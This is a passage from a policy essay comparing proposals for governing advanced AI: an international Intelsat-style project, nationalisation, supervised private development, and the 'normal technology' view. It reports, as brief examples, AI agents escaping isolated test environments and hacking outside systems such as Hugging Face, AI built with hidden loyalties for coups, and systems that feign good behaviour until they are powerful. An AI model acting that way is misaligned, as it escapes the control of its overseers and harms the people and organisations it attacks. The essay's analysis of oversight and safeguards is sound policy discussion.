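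MacAskill's model is Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) gives its history. The United States could have built the network alone, but it wanted to win over developing countries in the Cold War. When Intelsat began in 1964, the United States had 60.1% of the votes. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed its votes plus another 12.5%, so it could block any decision but needed some European support to pass these. A private American company, Comsat, managed the system and hired other companies to build the satellites. The satellites covered every continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

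The founders of "Intelsat for AGI" would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the chip industry. Other countries and very large companies could join later. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group, despite its chip factories, to make it more likely that China will join. He accepts that the group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's people, but thinks a broader arrangement may not be feasible.

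He divides ownership as follows:

| Owner | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founders together | 15% |
| All countries in good standing | 10% |
| Later buyers, including companies | 23% |

Votes are proportional to ownership, except that companies get none. Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine). These decisions include when to deploy a model, whether to release its weights, and what limits to put on its values. One such limit should prevent the model from being loyal to any single country or person.

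The United States could block any major decision, and so could any four of the other founders. But if companies bought the whole 23% and their nonvoting shares were left out of the count, the United States alone would hold more than two thirds of the remaining votes. A requirement for the founders' agreement would then be the only check on it. MacAskill's draft treaty omits this requirement, and a final treaty would need to include it.

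The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop its AI. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than the companies would otherwise attempt. Members would stop training frontier models for AI research outside the project, and the draft treaty would require approval and oversight for any training run above 10^27 FLOP.

Half the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could decrypt them unless two thirds of the founders agreed. MacAskill includes both measures mainly in case the United States tries to take over the project after it has built AGI.

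These safeguards would be difficult to build. A model can't do useful work while its weights are stored in nine separate safes. Chips have to process them, and a government that controls the building might be able to copy them then, unless the hardware protects them during use. That government could also cut the cable to a foreign kill switch. It would be better if the machines stopped automatically unless the other founders kept authorizing them to run, but then one founder's mistake or a cyberattack might shut down the whole project.

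MacAskill wants a monopoly mainly so that the project can slow down. With no close competitor, it could pause for a few months during an intelligence explosion without losing its lead, and he thinks even that could be hugely valuable. It could also develop useful abilities before dangerous ones and ban some uses altogether. The larger training runs would bring AGI sooner, which works against the aim of gaining time, but MacAskill would accept this in exchange for more control over what happens next. The trade is reasonable if the project pauses when it should, but otherwise the plan only makes the explosion come earlier.

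Countries outside the project would have reasons to cooperate. Those that stopped training frontier models would get a share of the profits, access to some of the project's AI and a promise that nobody would use it to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade. The other founders would bring the United States money, talent and a secure supply of chips. They could also threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment if the United States went ahead alone.

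MacAskill only tentatively thinks such a project is desirable and feasible. He worries that the arrangement would be very unusual, that bureaucracy would lead to worse decisions, and that it might concentrate more power than well-regulated private development would. He calls the specifics "almost certainly off-base". He also thinks American leaders are more likely to see AI as a very important invention, on the scale of electricity, than to expect an intelligence explosion. If so, they would have less reason to join. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) presents the proposal as work in progress from a line of research that the group doesn't currently plan to continue.

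Intelsat's members had agreed to replace their first arrangement with a permanent one, and when they did so in 1973, the United States accepted a limit of 40% of the votes. MacAskill would also make his arrangement temporary, with a permanent one due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. But a satellite network did not give its largest owner the means to ignore everyone else. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that, after a large enough explosion, the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice. Its smaller members might then have very little to bargain with.

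### Whether governments would abuse the power

A government that controlled superintelligence could use it against its own citizens. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who seizes power today needs help from many people, including soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the state running. Coups often fail because these people refuse. AI systems that could fight, administer and plan would let a small group seize power without them.

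Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways this could happen. A leader could openly replace people with AI systems that obey only that leader. Someone could build hidden loyalties into systems that appear to serve the public, and those loyalties might pass undetected into later systems and the army. Or a small group could keep the best AI to itself and use it to plan a coup, hack its opponents or develop weapons.

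Aschenbrenner's argument about command has a serious problem. He trusts the state partly because generals refuse illegal orders, but that protection disappears if machines replace the people who would have to carry them out. The president also starts with legal command of the armed forces, which no company's chief executive has. Hadshar and Davidson concluded that centralising development in a single Western project would probably do more harm than good, mainly because of the danger that power would be abused. They argued that rival projects would have the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing, and that competition would give the public better access to advanced AI. They were very unsure of their conclusion, but also warned against being confident that centralising would be good.

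Aschenbrenner thought the head of a private company that built superintelligence might be able to overthrow the US government. In *AGI and World Government*, however, Forethought judges a private company the least likely kind of builder to become a world government, because its own government can monitor it and take control by force. This somewhat reduces the concern about chief executives but does little to reduce the concern about presidents, since a government might take over a private project quickly, with no allies involved and no safeguards in place.

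Supporters of public development can best reply by proposing to spread control among several governments. Four reluctant founders could stop MacAskill's project from deploying a model, whereas no foreign government could stop an American national project from doing so. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also recommend training AI systems to refuse to help with coups, auditing them for hidden loyalties, and giving several independent bodies access to the strongest systems. A government could adopt all of these measures. But Hadshar and Davidson point out that checks inside a single project are a matter of policy, and an extremely powerful project could abandon them. Competing companies, by contrast, check one another because they want to survive in the market.

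### Whether governments would keep their word and act competently

The Soviet Union helped create the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development of biological weapons and came into force in 1975. The Soviets then expanded a secret programme to make them. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, and much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992.

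This counts against the idea that dangerous technology is safe once only states may develop it. A private firm could hardly have run a weapons programme of that size, hidden it for so long and then lied about the deaths with the authority of a superpower. Defenders of an international project can reply that the convention had no inspectors, whereas inspectors could watch large data centres. Inspection would work less well, as it would under a universal ban, if better algorithms reduced the number of chips required.

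Governments also make honest mistakes. Aschenbrenner himself describes how slowly Washington moved on the atomic bomb. After Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt in 1939, officials formed a committee, and the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for a grant of $6,000. The physicist Leo Szilard thought slow officials delayed the project by at least a year. When British scientists concluded in 1941 that a bomb was possible, the American committee ignored their report for months. If officials were as slow during an intelligence explosion, it could be over before they acted.

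Once the Manhattan Project was properly under way, it produced a bomb in about three years. Aschenbrenner thinks governments are slow to see a crisis but then capable of extraordinary effort, as in early 2020, when the United States went from ignoring Covid to shutting down within weeks. Contracting the technical work to companies would avoid some of the bureaucracy, but officials would still decide which approaches to fund. Thierer objects that they would be choosing among ideas that companies now test in competition with one another, and that innovation would suffer.

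A state developer also has trouble regulating itself. The Atomic Energy Commission, which Congress created in 1946, had to both promote atomic energy and protect the public from it. After years of criticism, Congress split it up in 1974 to separate the two jobs. A government that owned the leading AI project would have the same conflict of interest, with military secrecy added. One remedy is to give another agency or country the power to stop the project. That power is the most useful feature of the international plan, and a national project could partly copy it by putting its inspectors under a different branch of government.

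### Whether rivals would sabotage the project

A government project might provoke an attack. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, argue that no major power would stand by while a rival built superintelligence. The rival could dominate everyone else if it succeeded, and everyone might suffer if it lost control of the system. Either prospect gives other states a reason to stop the project before it finishes.

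Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. States would begin with spying and then use covert cyberattacks to spoil training runs. If those failed, they could attack power stations and cooling systems, and finally bomb the data centres. Since each side could do this to the other, each would hold back from an open bid for dominance. The three therefore oppose an American Manhattan Project for AI. They argue that it would be hard to hide and would alarm China into racing or attacking.

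The nuclear analogy is weaker than the name suggests. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a state might not notice a rival's software explosion. The state could strike too late, or strike a harmless project by mistake. Sabotage might also cause only a short delay, because researchers would keep what they had learned even after losing a training run.

Rivals might also attack a private project. China would have little reason to spare a data centre about to produce superintelligence just because it was privately owned. But a state project probably makes an attack more likely, because a public announcement that the US government intends to build superintelligence removes doubt about the military purpose. Hadshar and Davidson argue that combining all the chips in the West would give the United States a bigger lead, but might lead China to combine its own or try harder to steal the weights.

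MacAskill proposes giving outsiders a share of the benefits and a guarantee of their sovereignty. The benefits are easier to believe in than the guarantee, because a country can see money arrive but can't easily check what a project that might soon dominate the world intends to do afterwards. If China joined, it would have some votes and more information, but the United States would still hold the majority. A long pause that outsiders could verify might reassure them more than a promise, because they could see that the project was not using its lead.

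### Private custody of a strategic discovery

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers found the weaknesses in the preceding months while testing unreleased models. Caputo and colleagues report that the companies told the US government first and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". The companies did not name the affected algorithms. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026), they also restricted access to the findings and will not publish their methods.

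The companies said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which had a briefing from the US National Security Agency, agreed, and its chief technical officer called the discovery new and valid, according to Constantin's *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (2026). In the first half of 2027, both companies will move their own systems to newer post-quantum encryption, which does not share the weaknesses. ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) reports that they are also strengthening the safeguards on their commercial and internal models to stop the models from helping anyone attack widely used cryptography.

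Anthropic had made a different choice in July, when it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The paper describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a weakened version of the common cipher AES. Neither finding affected systems in use, so publishing them was harmless. The company went to the government when publication might have done harm. A cautious public laboratory would probably have made both decisions.

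This is good evidence that private companies can handle a strategic discovery responsibly. The government learned about the weaknesses without owning either company, and the companies gave defenders time to change their systems. The government handled its part less smoothly. On 2 December the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. In a separate statement the same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, reports that the lack of detail fed rumours that banks and much of the internet were days or weeks from being vulnerable.

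Governments have handled such secrets badly before. The NSA kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years so it could use it for spying. Hackers published the agency's attack tool in 2017, and within weeks North Korean hackers had used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals across Britain. An intelligence agency that found a weakness in the world's encryption would again be tempted to exploit it quietly, while a company that depends on that encryption has a stronger reason to get it fixed.

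But a few private employees now know where important encryption is weak, and the public has to take the companies' assessment largely on trust. The knowledge is also worth a great deal of money. Bitcoin's price fell sharply that week as investors guessed at what the discoveries meant, and anyone who knew which algorithms were affected could have used that knowledge to trade. The state could reduce this danger by imposing on company staff the kind of vetting and criminal penalties that protect government secrets, without taking over the research.

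Secrecy may not last long in either case. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months of each other, so a third developer, possibly abroad, might do the same. The companies argued against restricting American research on cryptography on the grounds that "American labs are not the only research labs". This is persuasive for encryption, because a replacement already exists and defenders benefit from an early warning. It would be much less persuasive for a discovery with no defence, because finding it first would mainly create another secret to steal.

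This case was also an easy test of private custody, because the companies and the government wanted much the same thing. It would have been harder if officials had wanted to keep the weaknesses for spying while the companies wanted to fix them, or if reporting a discovery had meant withdrawing a profitable model from sale.

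## The case for private development under public supervision

Some people who think an intelligence explosion is possible would still let private companies develop advanced AI, but would require them to report how they use AI in research, let in outside inspectors and slow down when necessary. Chan and colleagues made a detailed case for this in September 2026. The 22 co-authors include Hinton and Bengio, who had also signed the Statement on Superintelligence, and senior people at companies these rules would cover, such as OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark.

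Someone can consistently support both supervision and a ban on superintelligence. A government could hardly enforce the ban without knowing what companies were doing, and supervision would also cover the weaker systems that come first.

Chan and colleagues call the evidence for an explosion preliminary, and this uncertainty is a good reason to begin with supervision. A ban is harmful even if no explosion would have occurred. Reporting is less burdensome, and it would help governments decide whether they need to do more. But it helps only if the warning arrives in time and officials already have the power to act on it. Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare their responses in advance because an explosion would outpace normal policymaking.

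### Visibility into automated research

Companies use their best systems internally before anyone else sees them, so most of the evidence about an intelligence explosion would be inside the companies. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to send standard reports to officials and independent auditors.

These reports would show how each company divides its research spending among human staff, chips for experiments and chips for running AI researchers. Economists need those figures to estimate whether more AI labour would speed up progress or just leave more researchers waiting for chips. Companies would also report how much AI contributes to their research and how quickly their algorithms improve, which might reveal that an intelligence explosion had started. They would explain how they decide to use AI research systems more widely, how they oversee those systems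 and what has gone wrong, so that outsiders could judge the danger of losing control. Some companies already publish a few of these figures, but each chooses what to measure.

Governments could also require outsiders to test a system before the company uses it internally, or station inspectors inside the company. Chan and colleagues point to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps resident inspectors at American nuclear plants, and to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. A nuclear inspector has an advantage over an AI inspector, because engineers know roughly what temperatures and pressures a reactor can withstand. Banking is a closer parallel, but examiners worked inside the largest American banks before the 2008 financial crisis and did not prevent it.

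### A speed limit on AI research

Inspectors would achieve little unless someone could act on their findings. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies might have to meet certain conditions before continuing, such as showing that they can properly monitor their automated research. Regulators could also limit how much capability may increase in a given period. With help from data centre operators, they could prepare to pause particular AI research jobs without interrupting a hospital's use of the same company's model. Some tests would have to run on networks with no outside connection, because the agents in OpenAI's July incident were supposed to be isolated but found a way onto the internet.

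On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that Anthropic will start with a voluntary wait of 14 days. The company is also delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

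The mathematician Olle Häggström finds this absurdly inadequate. He had compared Amodei's earlier call for slower progress to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon slowing from 90 km/h to 50 when he ought to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he says he should have written 85 instead of 50.

Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude, Anthropic's AI, might follow once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would add at most 12 weeks, while waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. Older models could keep working during each wait, so the real delay would be shorter. But the new model could still do safety research in that time, since Anthropic's promise covers only research aimed at making future models more capable. The longer waits could therefore be quite valuable if safety researchers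 used them well.

Anthropic's wait applies only to a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities". If a law copied this wording, a company in second place could start using its new model immediately and catch up. That would keep any one company from getting too far ahead, but it would also give the leader less reason to support the law.

### Powers that could favour one company

Chan and colleagues warn that badly designed powers to slow research could let a government hold back every company except a favoured one. This would come close to the government monopoly that supervision is meant to avoid, without a vote. A government that owned shares in one developer, as some US officials have discussed, would also have a financial reason to be strict with the others.

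Rules that apply automatically are harder to abuse. Everyone can see whether a regulator has applied a published waiting period equally, but a power to stop any research that looks dangerous leaves much more room for favouritism. But lawmakers have to choose the trigger for an automatic rule in advance, and they may choose badly. A reasonable compromise would be to let officials pause research for a few weeks in an emergency and require a court to approve any longer pause.

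Companies might also shape the rules to suit themselves. Pachocki and Clark work for companies that would face these rules and would do better under supervision than under a ban or nationalisation. Their support for mandatory reports is still meaningful, because those reports would reveal things their employers now keep secret.

### Preparing for the effects

Even a well-run speed limit might fail, so Chan and colleagues also want governments to prepare for an intelligence explosion. Officials would write emergency plans for mass unemployment, international crises and loss of control, and learn to use AI safely in their own work so that they could react faster. Governments would fund better medical defences against engineered diseases. They could also use prizes, tax breaks or promises to buy future products to encourage the use of AI for safety research and work on neglected diseases.

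Other preparations would protect people from their own government. The government could publish the instructions that govern its AI systems, require those systems to obey the law, and ensure citizens have AI good enough to detect and challenge abuses. Internationally, states could share incident reports, run war games, and make clear how they would respond if a rival rapidly expanded its automated research.

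Most of these measures would be useful whoever built the AI, so they are only a weak argument for having private companies build it. But they do reduce the harm if supervision fails, which makes supervised private development less risky.

### Why the companies stay at the frontier

Companies that warn about catastrophe have to explain why they are building the technology. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that if Anthropic did not build AI, humanity would lose the benefits or AI would end up "in the hands of authoritarian powers". He believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. He also hopes to create a "race to the top", in which Anthropic shows that a careful company can succeed and its rivals then compete on safety.

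The argument about authoritarian powers is a good reason for some democratic country to stay at the frontier, but a much weaker reason for several American companies to race one another there. Aschenbrenner used much the same argument to support a government project. The "race to the top" is a better argument for private development in particular, but it works only if rivals copy Anthropic's caution more than they respond to its speed.

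Amodei no longer thinks that building AI carefully is enough. In September he wrote that Anthropic and others "must slow the pace" so that work on the risks can keep up. OpenAI had already joined Anthropic in June in calling for an international watchdog, according to Gizmodo.

Amodei (2026) begins *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* by arguing that the risk of disaster from building AI depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they are willing or required to hold it back. He rejects the idea that the risk is fixed. This is his clearest disagreement with MIRI. Inspectors can usefully insist on care if existing methods, applied carefully, can make a superintelligence safe, but if no existing method would work, they could only confirm that the company had done its best.

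### The White House Accord

The main form of federal supervision in December 2026 is an agreement that the companies can leave at any time. President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to check it again, and have independent board members oversee the whole system.

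The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed to some on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines for SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. By 31 December, each must form its safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The White House said the companies will also "aim to" hold a meeting of the independent board committee by then (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, The Jerusalem Post).

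The accord covers models during training as well as after release, so it applies to systems the public has never used. Its language on hacking is also well chosen, since Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed cases where their models got into outside systems or beyond their test environments.

The accord does not limit how fast AI may improve AI, and auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Each company hires its own auditor, who reports to its board. Accounting had a similar arrangement when Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts. After Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress created a board to inspect auditors. AI auditors have no such inspectors, and their first job will be to check controls for which minimum standards may not exist for another month.

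Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that companies should police themselves. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president also praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The accord's text leaves room for later laws, and the signatories disagree with some officials about how much remains to be done. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Amodei calls the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks credits the president with getting the companies to accept responsibility.

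### Laws on AI used only inside a company

A few governments have gone beyond promises and imposed legal requirements. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its strictest duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and take in over $500 million a year. These companies must publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including those from models they use only internally. They must also send summaries of their internal-use assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

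New York's RAISE Act follows California's law closely but gives companies 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

The European Union's code of practice is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it agree to assess severe risks, including loss of control, both while they develop a model and after its release. But the act mainly regulates models that companies put on the European market, and it largely exempts research and testing before then. A model that a company kept for its own research could therefore escape many of the rules.

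California's law covers a company's internal models, but it doesn't require the standard measurements that Chan and colleagues want. A company can describe the risks of those models without saying how much they speed up its research. Quarterly summaries are also too infrequent for an intelligence explosion. If a year's progress took only a month, a summary could be the equivalent of three years behind by the time officials read it.

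The penalties are small too. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, more than two million times that amount. Bad publicity might worry the company more than a fine. Neither state law lets officials stop research because it is going too fast.

### The leaders' call for control

On 21 September 2026, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission endorsed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the Finnish president's office published. They included Mark Carney of Canada, Friedrich Merz of Germany, Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa, and the foreign ministers of Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Neither the United States nor China was represented. A day later the count was 21 countries, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier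 AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The leaders want companies to test models before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and help every region get the expertise it needs. They also ask UN members to explore creating a new international institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

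This last idea fits the intelligence explosion better than the others, because a threshold could trigger a meeting before any company had released a product. Testing before deployment would miss most of the danger if "deployment" meant only public release. The leaders also call on companies to adopt "mandatory" testing, but companies cannot impose requirements on one another, so the leaders' own parliaments would have to make it mandatory.

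Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, welcomed the call but wanted more. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) asks countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, until researchers have made it safe. He notes that the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI had just proposed on-site inspectors. He fears governments might offer the companies protection from lawsuits in exchange for accepting oversight.

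### Competition and Anthropic's broken promise

The main objection to this position is that competition keeps companies from restraining themselves, because a company that pauses alone loses its customers and its lead to rivals. Basu mentions a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

The clearest example is Anthropic, whose Responsible Scaling Policy committed it from 2023 to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. In February 2026 the company withdrew its promise to do this unilaterally, arguing that if careful developers stopped alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. That argument may well be right, but critics of voluntary promises had predicted such a withdrawal.

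On 18 November, shortly before Anthropic's stock market launch, a group of prominent figures published a statement urging people to curb the company's political influence and reject its "reckless bid for technological dominance". The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker and Thomas Wolf, who co-founded Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents had hacked. Max Tegmark, who also signed, accuses Anthropic in the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) of warning the public about extinction while telling investors that self-improvement is its "competitive advantage". The institute adds that Anthropic refused to back an earlier California safety bill until legislators had removed key provisions.

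Amodei set out the company's position twelve days later in his second essay. He answers the charge of recklessness by arguing that developers' choices can change the risk, and that Anthropic has begun to slow down while it asks for a law to slow everyone. The delay is real, but investors evidently did not expect it to cost the company much. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, which supports Häggström's view that the restraint is too small.

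Anthropic's retreat is strong evidence against relying on voluntary promises, but much weaker evidence against compulsory supervision. If a law made every American company wait, none would fall behind its American competitors by doing so. Like Amodei, Anthony Aguirre, the president of the Future of Life Institute, wants binding legislation, but he also asks Anthropic to stop its work on self-improvement at once, before any law makes its competitors stop too.

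An American law would still leave Chinese developers free to continue. If the leading American company were three months ahead, a 90-day wait could use up much of its lead, and Congress would be under pressure to shorten the wait. Brakel therefore wants governments to invest in hardware that could verify an agreement between the United States and China.

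## The case that the danger is overstated

Some people see no need for special restrictions on who may build AI because they reject the premises behind them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, published the best-known version of this view, *AI as Normal Technology*, with the Knight Institute in April 2025. They call AI "normal" in the way electricity and the internet are, so they expect it to transform the economy, but over decades. They think people can stay in control without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs. Their analysis leaves out military AI, so it does not answer people who want governments to take over AI for military reasons.

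### Intelligence and power

Good worried about a machine more intelligent than any person, but Narayanan and Kapoor think the danger depends on power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better tools and more knowledge. AI is one of those tools, so Narayanan and Kapoor think an AI system should be compared with people who use AI. They doubt that the system would do much better, except in tasks like chess, where speed matters most. They predict, for example, that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading someone to act against their own interests.

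Narayanan and Kapoor argue that losing control of an AI system takes two steps. The system's abilities give it power, and it then uses that power against people's wishes. Researchers who fear superintelligence mostly try to prevent the second step by giving the system good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would prevent the first by giving a program access only to what its task requires, making its actions reversible, and installing circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a limit.

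Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to trust a system with important decisions only after it has done well at minor ones. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as fast as possible and it stole them, its owners would redesign it long before they let it run a factory. This would catch a system that takes orders too literally, but not one that behaves well until it has enough power to stop pretending. They regard such deception as an engineering problem that developers can solve by inspecting the system's internals and using other AI to detect it.

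Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, builds a mathematical model of the same distinction. An agent makes discoveries by choosing hypotheses and testing them. Its intelligence, β, is the chance that it picks the best hypothesis available instead of choosing at random. If a fraction *r* of the hypotheses are productive, the chance that a test pays off is

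β + (1 − β)*r*.

An agent with β = 0.9 can progress at most nine times as fast as one with β = 0.1, however hard the problem is, because each test takes both agents the same time. In Luuk's simulations, even an agent that always made the best choice needed 902 units of time to finish in a physical domain, where tests were slow, compared with 9.4 in a digital one. Requiring authorisation for some steps in the digital domain cut the superintelligent agent's advantage over an ordinary one from 8.6 times to 2.8 times.

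The limit of nine depends on Luuk's choice of 0.1 for an ordinary agent. If the right figure were 0.001, the limit would be 900. The model also follows a single agent, whereas a company with millions of copies could run many tests at once. The model is most convincing for work such as drug trials, which must wait for patients' bodies to respond. Luuk accepts that the bottlenecks are weaker in purely digital work, which includes much of AI research. Physical limits might therefore slow AI's effects on the world without slowing AI's improvement much.

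Proponents of a ban can also reply that AI would not need to seize power, because people would hand it over. Amadori and colleagues describe a route to extinction in which AI systems gradually replace people in economic, political and social roles. Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to prevent this, since poorly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes. But owners would have little reason to keep checking a system that made few mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves expect that if a person had to approve every decision, usually either that person would approve them without real scrutiny or the firm would lose to a less careful competitor. They hope audits and automatic monitoring will preserve control at a lower cost.

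### Slow adoption as a safeguard

A new AI method changes how people live only after companies turn it into products and people reorganise their work around those products. Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is electricity, which took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station to show up clearly in productivity figures. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings and the jobs inside them.

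Software spreads faster than motors, but habits still change slowly. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, yet it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a sepsis-prediction tool that had done well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One clue it had learned to use was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess in hours, while self-driving cars took more than two decades because they had to learn on real roads.

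If this pattern continues, a sudden advance in a laboratory would not change society suddenly, and regulators would have time to respond. The economic part of the claim has held up fairly well. In May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor answered a critic in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* Even the critic accepted that AI's effects on the wider economy so far looked like those of a normal technology.

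The same critic still thought that cyberattacks and biological weapons justified "extraordinary" measures, including limits on what companies may release. These views are compatible because an attacker does not have to wait for society to adopt AI. A criminal group can use a new model on the day it comes out, while a hospital may take years to replace its software, so slow adoption makes the danger worse. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to help defenders adopt AI faster, so they do not assume that slow adoption always reduces the danger.

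AI companies also adopt their own inventions quickly. In February 2026 the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* forecast that each leading company's effective workforce would grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a few years, nearly all of it AI. A company can automate its own research without customers or, in most places, a regulator's approval. Narayanan and Kapoor think this matters less than it seems, because harm comes mainly from deploying AI, not developing it. A clear counterexample is that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026.

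Slow adoption also gives people no warning about systems they have never seen. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 443*, quotes a report on automated research that predicts human oversight of AI research "would likely decline" as AI does more of the work. It also predicts that faster progress would be harder for people to notice, understand and correct. An intelligence explosion inside one company could be well advanced before slow adoption elsewhere made a difference.

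### Whether intelligence can grow without limit

Jerry Kaplan, who teaches a course on the effects of AI at Stanford, doubts that anyone can measure intelligence. In *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* (Persuasion, 2026), he compares it to beauty or virtue, and cites the psychologist Howard Gardner's theory that people have many kinds of intelligence, such as musical and interpersonal. He adds that improvement always reaches a limit. A programmer might cut the time a browser takes to fetch a page from ten seconds to one, then to a tenth of a second, but no browser can fetch a page before the user asks for it.

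Kaplan could be right on both points and AI could still be dangerous. Proponents can name the particular abilities they fear instead of talking about intelligence, as Sanders and Casar do in their bill's list of precursor traits. A limit on improvement is reassuring only if it is near the human level, and Kaplan's browser became a hundred times faster before it got close to its limit.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence exists and that machines may approach the human level. He disputes the claim that self-improving machines would then quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Even if their intelligence doubled every two years, it would take 20 years to grow a thousandfold. Most proponents therefore assume hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes less time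 than the one before and intelligence becomes infinite on a definite date. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

Accelerating growth rarely lasts. World population grew roughly hyperbolically for much of the twentieth century before slowing, and a 1960 projection had it becoming infinite by 2026. Thorstad concludes that proponents need strong evidence that machine intelligence would keep growing this way through many rounds of improvement, especially as good ideas get harder to find and hardware runs into physical limits.

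Thorstad thinks the leading philosophical arguments for an intelligence explosion fall well short of what is needed. Chalmers assumed that more intelligent designers always produce proportionately more intelligent machines. His evidence was that Alan Turing was only somewhat abler than an average person, yet he designed a computer while the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad answers that one case from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, cannot show what would happen after many rounds of improvement. In addition, many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers.

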